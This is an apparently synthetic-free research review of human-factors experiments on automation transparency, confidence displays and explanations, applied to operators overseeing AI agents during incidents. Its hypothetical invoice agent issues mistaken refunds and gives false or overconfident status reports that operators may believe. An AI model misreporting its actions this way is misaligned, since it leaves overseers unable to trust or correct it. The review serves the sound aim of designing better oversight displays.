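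Two experiments from 2002 varied how much of a procedure the computer carried out. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures, although most of the participants were engineers working alone. In the other, licensed operators had higher situation awareness when more of the procedure was automated. Automating procedures does not by itself seem to make crews helpless.

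The available results don't show which of the remaining explanations is correct. A better test would have well-practiced crews use the same start-up automation twice, with its activity shown beside the equipment it controls in one run and on a separate screen in the other. Without that test, we can say only that the benefit of transparency for simple devices may not extend to agents, not that transparency fails for agents.

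### Ecological displays and faults that nobody anticipated

A conventional control-room display is a diagram of pipes, pumps and valves with a reading beside each. An ecological display shows the physical relations that should hold between the readings. For example, it might compare the mass flowing into a vessel with the mass flowing out, or the heat that steam loses with the heat that cooling water gains. A leak upsets the mass balance whatever its cause, so the display can reveal a fault that its designers did not anticipate. Diagnosing faults with an ecological display is therefore the closest nuclear parallel to diagnosing a new kind of agent failure.

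Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested such displays with six licensed crews on a simulator of a 1,200-megawatt reactor. The crews worked at an identical plant. Lau and colleagues had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side, so they scored only the operator responsible for it. They compared three designs:

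- **Traditional:** a computer version of the plant's own wall panels.
- **Advanced:** the same diagrams with small trend graphs and some other graphics.
- **Ecological:** displays built around relations such as the balance of mass and energy.

Each crew trained for seven hours and then worked through six scenarios, only three of which plant procedures could resolve. In every scenario, a fault developed for five to ten minutes before any alarm sounded, and the crew then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with it. Experts had written down the best responses in advance, and an observer awarded points for each one the operator carried out.

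The ecological displays had no significant advantage overall (p = 0.41). They helped only with noticing, before the first alarm, a fault that procedures did not cover. The statistical interaction behind this result accounted for 12% of the variance in scores (p = 0.02). Once the alarms had started, the choice of display made almost no difference, even for the unfamiliar faults where the theory predicted a benefit.

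The study had only six operators, and each contributed a single score for every combination of display, scenario type and phase. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators found the work, so the result depends partly on that adjustment. However, the operators had only seven hours to learn the new displays, while the traditional ones reproduced panels they already knew, which should have put the ecological design at a disadvantage.

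An alert pages the operator of an AI agent, so the operator normally arrives at the point where ecological displays stopped helping. The relations those displays show might therefore be more useful as triggers for alerts than as something to look at afterwards. For the invoice agent, the relation would be that total refunds should never exceed the total that customers have overpaid, according to the payment service. In the invented case, customers paid only once, so the first refund would break this rule and trigger an alert, even if nobody had foreseen that a billing export could list every invoice twice.

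Money, stock levels and row counts in a database have such a relation because they have to balance, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that researches a market or drafts contracts.

### Ship navigators reading a collision-avoidance system

Nuclear crews control a plant over hours. A navigator supervising an autonomous ship has a task closer to an agent operator's, since both review the system's planned actions and judge whether to allow them.

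van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, asked 34 navigators to interpret the displays of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They created sixteen traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much the display revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The displays had a solid basis in the work itself. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers had observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, then developed the designs in workshops with five.

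More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness and did not increase their mental workload. However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise applying transparency carefully where time is critical.

Complex traffic worsened nearly every measure at every level of transparency, including situation awareness, workload and the time navigators needed. The exception was comprehension, the middle of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. With more transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. This is encouraging for incidents, which tend to be complicated, but operators still need extra time to gain that understanding.

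Whether the extra reading time is worthwhile depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If the agent issues thirty refunds a minute, it will issue ten more during twenty extra seconds of reading, which is acceptable if the reading prevents a wrong decision about the other 1,800. An agent that is deleting customer records could do irreparable harm in the same twenty seconds. A sensible display would show the current and next planned actions first and keep the reasoning one click away. This suggestion is based on the extra time that van de Merwe and colleagues measured, although they did not test a display that reveals its information in stages.

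A navigator can check the reasoning against the visible traffic and the rules of the sea that every navigator learns, but the operator of a language-model agent may have nothing comparable for checking a chain of thought.

### Army aviators and an optional panel

A US Army study seems at first to contradict the navigator experiment. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. On a desktop simulation, the aviators had to put out warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks, all at once. Software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. It could take over a job when the estimate was too high and hand one back when the estimate was too low. The researchers set the software to score about 80% on most jobs, so it was helpful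 but clearly fallible.

The experiment varied the display and the type of handoff. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, while the opaque display showed only the automation switches. With voluntary handoff, the software suggested a change and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the software made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session under each of the four combinations, with freeze probes to measure situation awareness.

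Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel increased workload, impaired multitasking and monitoring, and reduced both comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoff as the default. But the averages in their own report support only a small part of this conclusion:

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
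|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Self-rated workload, from 0 to 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

By these figures, aviators with the transparent panel were significantly better at multitasking, slightly but significantly better at monitoring the lights, and far better at projection, also a significant difference. Only their comprehension was significantly worse. Their own workload ratings hardly changed, either during the sessions or afterwards.

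The most likely cause of the contradiction is a reversed sign. Vogl and colleagues flipped the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, combined them with other measures into a composite, and then read high composite values as efficient performance. The opaque sessions had the high values, which under the flipped scoring would mean worse performance. Alternatively, the table may be wrong and the conclusion right. Either way, the study is not good evidence that transparency increases workload, so it doesn't justify hiding information from operators.

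The gain in projection should also be interpreted cautiously. One of the projection questions asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which someone could answer perfectly without any idea of what the automation would do next. The transparent panel also gave aviators some influence over how the software made its decisions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more information from the effect of more control.

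The results for handoff are easier to trust because the averages and the conclusions agree. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 with voluntary handoff and 0.64 with forced handoff. One comprehension question asked which jobs the software had taken over in the previous round, and people probably remember a change better if they approved it themselves. The aviators also did much better on the radio task with voluntary handoff.

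Vogl and colleagues also report higher trust with voluntary handoff, but they measured trust partly by how little the aviators looked at tasks the software was doing. When automation performs at about 80%, looking less often may be a mistake.

### What applies to diagnosing a software agent

These professionals already understood what they were looking at, from daily work or training. The turbine operators ran the same kind of plant every day, and the aviators had to reach 60% on every job before the experiment began. An on-call operator may never have seen the invoice agent at work, so a display that reads "300 refunds in ten minutes" would also have to show that a normal day has four.

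The aviators were also present from the start and knew which changes they had approved. Someone who arrives at two in the morning would not get this advantage of voluntary handoff unless the software records who approved each action and shows this to the new operator. The Army software also took over work from a busy pilot, while an operator in an incident is usually trying to take control away from the agent.

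The nuclear result for simple devices probably applies best to AI agents. Spending limits, permission checks, schedulers and automatic shutoffs are ordinary programs with definite states, much like interlocks and protections, and they can report those states without help from the language model. A display could show that the $500 limit has blocked 12 refunds since midnight, or that the automatic shutoff is disabled. The operator could then see which controls still restrict the agent, though not the agent's reasoning.

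In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that experiments with students on simple tasks have predicted little about professionals in complex work, and that simple and complex systems differ in kind. The same argument applies to using control-room results for a fleet of software agents. They also found no useful guidance in the research on whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with a single one that represents them all. Companies that run dozens of agents on one task now face that choice, and the experiments in this section don't settle it.

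*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites both the nuclear and the navigator experiments as evidence that transparency generally helps experts, which overstates the results of Experiment 3. It also notes that experts in such studies are often supervising or monitoring automation, whereas laboratory participants judge one piece of advice at a time. This makes the expert studies more realistic, but none of these experiments varied whether the display's account of the automation was accurate, which is a large gap for incident work. They can show that navigators understood a system better when they saw its reasoning, but not whether the navigators would have noticed if that reasoning had been false.

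## Experiments on advice for uninhabited vehicles, and the pooled evidence

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have measured how often people accept wrong advice from automation, using students and a simpler task than the professionals had. The students choose uninhabited vehicles (drones, driverless ground vehicles or crewless boats) for missions, with advice from a program that is wrong on a fixed share of missions. The researchers decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, so they can count how many wrong recommendations the students accept with each display.

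Showing the program's reasoning has usually made people better at accepting good advice but seldom better at refusing bad advice, which an operator must do when an agent's account of itself is false.

### How the task works

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a version of the task in which each mission shows a map with a search area and two vehicles. Each vehicle has three scores: the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it will use. Lower scores are better. Each mission also gives each score a weight, for example 80% for time and 10% each for the other two. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, which raise or lower a vehicle's score by a stated amount if they lie on its route. The student has to adjust the scores for these conditions, apply the weights and pick a vehicle.

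The program, called the Recommender, does the same calculation and presents its choice as Plan A. The student has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or switch to Plan B, and then learns whether that decision was right. Plan A is wrong on 25 of every 100 missions, because the program has missed a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both.

The low-transparency display shows only how heavily the program weighs each score. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the program rates as better on each score, and bar graphs of the adjusted scores, with symbols above the bars for the conditions the program took into account. If the program has missed the rain, the rain symbol is on the map but not above the bar. If it has miscalculated the effect of the rain, the number beside the symbol is wrong. Anyone who compares the graph with the map can therefore find the error. The researchers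 also put harmless errors into a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that students could not simply reject Plan A whenever they noticed a mistake.

### What 131 students accepted and rejected

The 131 undergraduates first practiced on 20 missions without the program. Each then completed 200 missions with it, half with low transparency and half with high.

| Average result | Low transparency | High transparency |
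|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
| Incorrect advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c; more negative means more agreement) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Self-rated workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

*Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025) fixes one table in the original article, where the two hit rates were swapped. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in correct rejections.

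In a block of 100 missions, the average student with low transparency refused about 10.5 of the 75 correct recommendations and accepted 7 of the 25 incorrect ones. With high transparency, the average student refused about 6.8 correct recommendations and accepted about 6.8 incorrect ones, so almost all of the improvement came from refusing fewer correct recommendations.

Most students could probably have spent longer comparing the graph with the map, since correct decisions with high transparency took less than 11 of the available 25 seconds. The extra information made them decide a second faster, feel less burdened and trust the program more, which would look like success in a user survey.

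In the practice missions, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time without any advice. With the program's advice, their overall accuracy, calculated from the hit and correct rejection rates, was about 82.5% with low transparency and 86.5% with high. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first, when the students had the least experience. But it suggests that an aid that is right three times in four adds little for people who are already right more often than that, unless they can see how it reached its advice.

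### Why sensitivity can rise while bad advice still gets through

The sensitivity figure improved considerably in this experiment, although students caught hardly any more errors. To see how this can happen, suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong. Suppose also that a new display raises a person's hit rate from 80% to 90% and their correct rejection rate from 60% to 62%.

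The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, or 100% minus the correct rejection rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative.

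- **Old display:** d′ = z(80%) − z(40%) = 0.842 + 0.253 ≈ 1.10
- **New display:** d′ = z(90%) − z(38%) = 1.282 + 0.305 ≈ 1.59

Sensitivity has risen by about 45% and overall accuracy from 75% to 83%, but the person still accepts 9.5 of the 25 wrong recommendations, down from 10.

The improvement is missing because the person became readier to agree with whatever the program recommends. Researchers measure this agreement bias as c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. Here c moves from −0.29 to −0.49. If sensitivity had risen to 1.59 while c stayed at −0.29, the hit rate would have been about 86% and the correct rejection rate about 69%, and the person would have accepted only 7.7 wrong recommendations.

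A gain of eight percentage points in accuracy is valuable in routine work, but during an incident more of what the agent reports may be false. If 75 of the 100 recommendations were wrong and the person's two rates stayed the same, the new display would raise accuracy only from 65% to 69%.

Believing a false report is also more harmful than doubting a true one. An operator who doubts a true report from the invoice agent loses a few minutes checking it, while one who believes a false "all refunds authorized" lets the remaining 1,800 refunds go out. For incident work, the number of false reports operators accept is therefore a better test of a display than d′.

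### When people expect the aid to be wrong

The two rates may change during an incident, since an alert gives the operator a reason for suspicion. A 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues suggests that this suspicion could help. They told participants before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. According to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, higher transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew that reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high, perhaps because they then didn't look closely enough at the extra information.

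This is probably the most encouraging result for incident displays. But it may not apply to an operator who distrusts the agent and still trusts the status panel because the panel has been accurate every day for six months. It would help if the alert also showed which parts of the panel came from the agent.

Higher stakes can make people more careful too. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could check the program's advice with a calculator, but doing so cost them a little money. When a wrong decision would cost them more, they used the calculator more often and rejected more bad advice. When the program was more transparent, they checked less often and their decisions were no more accurate.

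Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because people decided faster. That is reasonable when the stakes are low and the advice is usually good. In an incident, the time saved would not justify less checking, because the calculator was an independent check and the explanation came from the program that might be wrong.

### Gains and losses in the other vehicle experiments

Some of the best results for transparency come from Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Their participants managed a mixed group of robotic vehicles with help from an agent. Participants used the agent's advice more accurately when the agent was more transparent, and this didn't slow them down or add to their workload. According to Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its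 Impact*, participants' trust rose only when the display also showed the agent's uncertainty.

In 2021, Bhaskara and colleagues found the opposite in another vehicle task. With more transparency, people agreed with the program more, rejected less of its bad advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. So transparency can make people miss errors that they would otherwise have caught.

Loft's group then tested people who were busy or rushed, as operators in an incident usually are. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) gave participants other tasks to do at the same time. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, compared a 25-second time limit with a 12-second one. In both experiments, transparency improved sensitivity, mostly because people accepted more good advice, but it did not make up for the accuracy lost to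 the extra tasks or the time pressure.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, high transparency increased the hit rate, sensitivity and trust, and reduced decision time and workload. It did not increase correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the program. The pool evidently leaves out Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment, since sensitivity rose in all four of the older experiments in it. Including that experiment would presumably make the average less favorable.

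In all these experiments, the program gives a recommendation as well as an explanation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering automation transparency*, point out that the recommendation may itself promote agreement bias, and that it might be better to give people the extra information and let them decide. For the invoice agent, a display built this way would show the number of refunds sent, the total that customers had overpaid and the memory note, without adding that the refunds "appear legitimate".

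An operator would face some difficulties that the students did not. The students were told the right answer after every mission, so they had 200 chances to learn how the program fails, whereas an operator may see one serious incident in a year. The students' display also showed the program's actual calculation, including its mistakes. A language model's explanation may leave out the mistake, and then even a careful reader could not find it in the explanation.

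On the other hand, the students were beginners, and their performance was still improving when the experiments ended. Experienced operators might make better use of the same information.

### Explanations that people have to open

Keeping an agent's reasoning one click away saves reading time, but it works only if people open the reasoning when they need it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people do this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, who could choose low or high transparency on each mission. The program was right 80% of the time, and opening the extra information caused no delay and little clutter.

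The students opened it on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other. In the second experiment, where they could click a button at any time during a mission, 21 of the 88 never did. They tended to choose high transparency for missions they had rated as difficult. A larger penalty for a wrong decision made almost no difference, with rates of 37% on low-risk missions and 40% on high-risk ones.

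Giving people the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than always showing them the low or the high version. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped people would read the information more carefully if they had asked for it, but found no evidence of this.

The first experiment also shows agreement bias almost in isolation. When students could not choose, the explanation mainly led them to agree more often. High transparency raised the hit rate from 88% to 92% but left sensitivity unchanged, and correct rejections were slightly but not significantly lower.

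This suggests that an agent display can keep a long explanation behind a button but should always show evidence against the agent's account. If the agent claims to be correcting double charges and the payment service has no record of any, that fact should appear beside the claim, because an operator who finds the claim plausible would have no reason to click.

### Confidence displays

A display could also warn people when an automated system has low confidence in its output. In the experiment with 131 students, 67 saw a label on every mission saying that the Recommender was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the recommendations were right at those rates (45 of every 50 and 30 of every 50).

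Students who saw the labels did no better overall than students who did not. They did pay attention to them:

| Average result | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The labels changed how readily students accepted the program's advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. Students accepted incorrect advice 36% of the time when the program was confident and 26% of the time when it was less confident. The gap remained under high transparency, where students saw the graphs and rejected 67% of the confident errors and 75% of the less confident ones.

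Agreeing more often with confident advice makes sense if the confidence labels are accurate. During an incident they may not be, because whatever misled the agent can also make it confident. The invoice agent, misled by a faulty billing export and a memory note, could well report high confidence that the customers paid double.

Other experiments on confidence displays have had mixed results. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that pilots deciding how to deal with ice were less likely to follow wrong advice when they could see the system's current confidence. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* explains that the advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time when confidence was low. Pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some said they did.

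Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found no benefit from confidence ratings when students steered a ship to avoid collisions. Explaining in advance which factors the advice was based on seemed to work better. In an earlier experiment with a version of the same task, people followed the advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. Students given the explanation followed it more often and kept a safer distance from other ships. However, the program calculated its advice differently in the earlier experiment, which may account for some of the improvement.

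A confidence display therefore seems most useful when low confidence almost always means that the advice is wrong. Few agents are likely to meet that condition. A source label avoids this problem because it does not indicate how likely a statement is to be true, but none of these experiments tested one.

### Why the reviews of transparency disagree

Researchers have reviewed this literature several times and reached different conclusions. In a systematic review of 17 experiments, Van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding to mental workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work.

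Sargent, Walters and Wickens did a meta-analysis in 2023, combining the effect sizes from separate experiments. It covered both normal operation and failures of the automation. Pharmer and colleagues report that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy in this analysis and a medium one for speed. Transparency also improved people's situation awareness and made them depend more on the automation.

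In contrast, Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because an average can be too uncertain to show whether there is one. An experiment by Rajabiyazdi with 24 participants and a machine-learning system for planning maintenance also found no evidence that showing a rationale helped people rely on the system appropriately, though that is a small sample for detecting anything but a large effect. The summary of a talk by Rajabiyazdi for TorCHI, a Toronto group for researchers and designers, describes contradictory results "even in similar contexts".

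The reviews disagree partly because "transparency" covers very different things. Sargent and colleagues included raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works. In Pharmer and colleagues' own experiments, the instructions seemed to help and the confidence ratings did not, so a review's average depends on how many experiments of each kind it includes. The reviews also use different methods. A narrative review can report a trend when most results point the same way, whereas a meta-analysis estimates an average and its uncertainty, which grows when the results conflict.

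The choice of outcome measure probably matters more for incidents. If people follow good advice too seldom, as they did in the earlier version of the ship task, any display that persuades them to agree more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the advice is wrong. Sargent and colleagues found higher accuracy and greater dependence, as one would expect if this happened in many of the experiments, but their findings do not prove that it did.

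On this reading, the favorable reviews and the vehicle experiments are compatible, because when advice is mostly right, transparency can improve average performance and still leave people accepting nearly as many errors as before. Anyone using these reviews to justify an incident display should check the correct rejection rate.

### The record of the SAT model

The SAT model, which sets out three levels of information to show, guided the design of many of these displays, including the low and high versions in Loft's experiments. Its developers, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, call it an effective tool for building shared understanding and well-calibrated trust in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2018). Another of their papers, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reports that operators'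 performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent.

Bhaskara's 2017 review for Australia's defense department reported less consistent results. It found only five studies that had compared different levels of transparency, and Jessie Chen, the model's lead developer, co-authored most of them. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments further information made performance worse. Results for trust and usability conflicted.

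Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, although the model is named after it. Awareness improved when the display added the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty. This result doesn't fit the model well, because uncertainty is part of the model's third level.

The usual experimental design makes it hard to tell which level is responsible for a result, because each display adds to the one before, changing both the kind and the amount of information. If the fullest display does worst, the projections may be unhelpful, or the screen may show too much. A fairer test would compare displays of equal length, one with the agent's reasoning and another with its projections.

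The model is still useful as a list of things to consider. Designers of AI agents might combine it with a scheme Joseph Lyons published in 2013, which also covers how a robot gathers information about its surroundings. Bhaskara gives the example of a robot that combines satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over if someone has tampered with the sensors. The operator of the invoice agent needs the same kind of knowledge about the billing export. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson compared four such schemes in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (2020), so designers have others to draw on.

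### Automation that chooses and acts

The vehicle program only gives advice, and nothing happens until the student decides, but an AI agent often chooses an action and carries it out. Pooled results from 18 experiments, most of them with students, suggest that failures are harder to deal with when a system does both.

Those experiments compared degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the automation took over. The analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51) and somewhat lower workload (−0.24), but also with poorer situation awareness (−0.29) and worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

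The trade-off looked much steeper where automation went from analyzing information to selecting actions. For those comparisons, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only two experiments. Still, it makes sense that people who have been choosing the actions themselves are better prepared to take over.

The analysis also found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm from breakdowns, but 18 experiments were too few to rule out a benefit. Requiring approval for large batches of refunds would keep a person involved in choosing actions, with or without a better display. That person would still need evidence from outside the agent, or they might simply accept its recommendation.

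### From awareness to performance

Many studies judge a display by whether it improves situation awareness, on the assumption that better awareness leads to better decisions. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) tested the link between awareness and performance using 678 results from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, so awareness accounted for about 7% of the variance in performance. The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve task performance.

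A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), is a little more positive. It combined 265 results from 87 studies, some on what influences awareness and others on what it leads to, and describes the link between awareness and performance as moderate. Part of the difference may be wording. Researchers often call a correlation just under 0.3 moderate, while Bakdash and colleagues asked whether such a correlation is strong enough to support theories that treat awareness as a main cause of performance.

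We should expect some weakness in the link, because an operator who understands an incident perfectly may still lack permission to stop the agent. Freeze probes also cover many facts, only a few of which may matter for the decision.

A high awareness score is therefore indirect evidence that a display will work in an incident. A more direct test would be to replay past incidents to operators with some false statements planted in the agent's status line, and count how many of the false statements they believe. The replays should also include true statements, so an operator cannot get a perfect score by distrusting everything.

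## Showing people how a predictive model works: do they catch its mistakes?

Computer scientists have run experiments much like the vehicle ones using predictive models, which are programs that estimate something unknown, such as a price, from known facts. They show some people how the model works and others only its output, then compare how well each group notices when the model is badly wrong. In the best-known of these experiments, people who could see the model's formula were worse at noticing, even though knowing a formula should make it easier to spot a case it doesn't fit.

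### Apartment prices and a formula that overvalued bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate, with a model's help, what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. The model was a simple formula. One version used two features, floor area ($1,000 per square foot) and bathrooms ($350,000 each), and the other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the dollar amount for each feature (a clear model) and others saw only the predicted price (a black box). Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

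In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, although copying the model's price would have made them more accurate on average.

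The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for the balance between the two, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the figure of $350,000 per bathroom corrected this overestimate less than people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did a clear model make people worse at correcting the large error? |
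|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they heard of the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output; half the people saw a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, meaning that the figures on the screen may have kept people from noticing that the apartment was odd. The other is that people may have stuck too close to a number they had already written down. Those with the clear model could guess its inflated price quite accurately, and they saw that guess when they made their own estimate. In the third experiment, participants saw their own earlier estimate instead, and the harm disappeared.

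The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people still did worse with the clear model, so guessing first cannot fully explain the effect. The warning, in red, told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. It improved people's corrections and removed the clear model's disadvantage. But it was a very explicit hint, and an agent display could show a similar one only if separate software had already identified the case as unusual.

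### Data scientists, reviews and law school questions

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 professional data scientists examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Each used one of two popular tools that chart how much each fact about a person contributes to the prediction.

There were six problems to find. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

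Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important facts look the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, so they paid some attention to the charts' contents, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for deployment than not. For each chart, no more than 6% could accurately explain the score axis. People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy, so training probably helps.

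Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a flaw in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. The AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so people would have scored higher simply by agreeing with it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Those who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or a short argument.

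The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% without them and 88% with highlights explaining the AI's answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, it raised accuracy by five percentage points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognize those mistakes unaided.

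### Reasoning and sources from language models

These studies used formulas and small classifiers. A language model writes its explanations in fluent prose, which could make them either easier to check or more persuasive.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates science and math problems that few of them could solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. In both experiments, the AI's answers were wrong half the time.

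| Study | What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Answer and links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| | Answer and full chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| | Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
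| | Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| | Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Kim and colleagues' explanations made people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, as Bansal and colleagues would have predicted. Palod and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought does the same, but in their figures acceptance rose only for correct answers. Showing people an argument for the answer did raise acceptance of wrong answers by four percentage points, but with 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, that is about four judgments out of 100.

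A third result is more favorable to explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance on the model, and people often used the accompanying evidence to recognize misleading explanations.

The older pattern therefore holds only in part. Explanations from language models still make people more likely to accept correct answers, and one-sided explanations have rarely made people much better at rejecting wrong answers. This resembles the agreement bias in the vehicle tasks. The recent studies disagree about whether explanations make people worse at rejecting wrong answers.

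### Overload, signs of competence and misdirected attention

When an explanation keeps people from noticing a mistake, the right fix depends on why. People may have too much to read, and the display should then be shorter. They may assume the system is competent because it gives an explanation, and shortening the explanation would not fix that. Or the explanation may distract them from the one odd fact, which the display should then point out.

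The comparison between the two clear models of apartment prices is the best test of reading load, because one showed eight amounts, the other showed two, and little else differed. People who saw eight amounts were the worst at guessing the model's output and at pricing ordinary apartments, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. But the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the large error, and even showing two amounts, which is hardly an overload, did harm.

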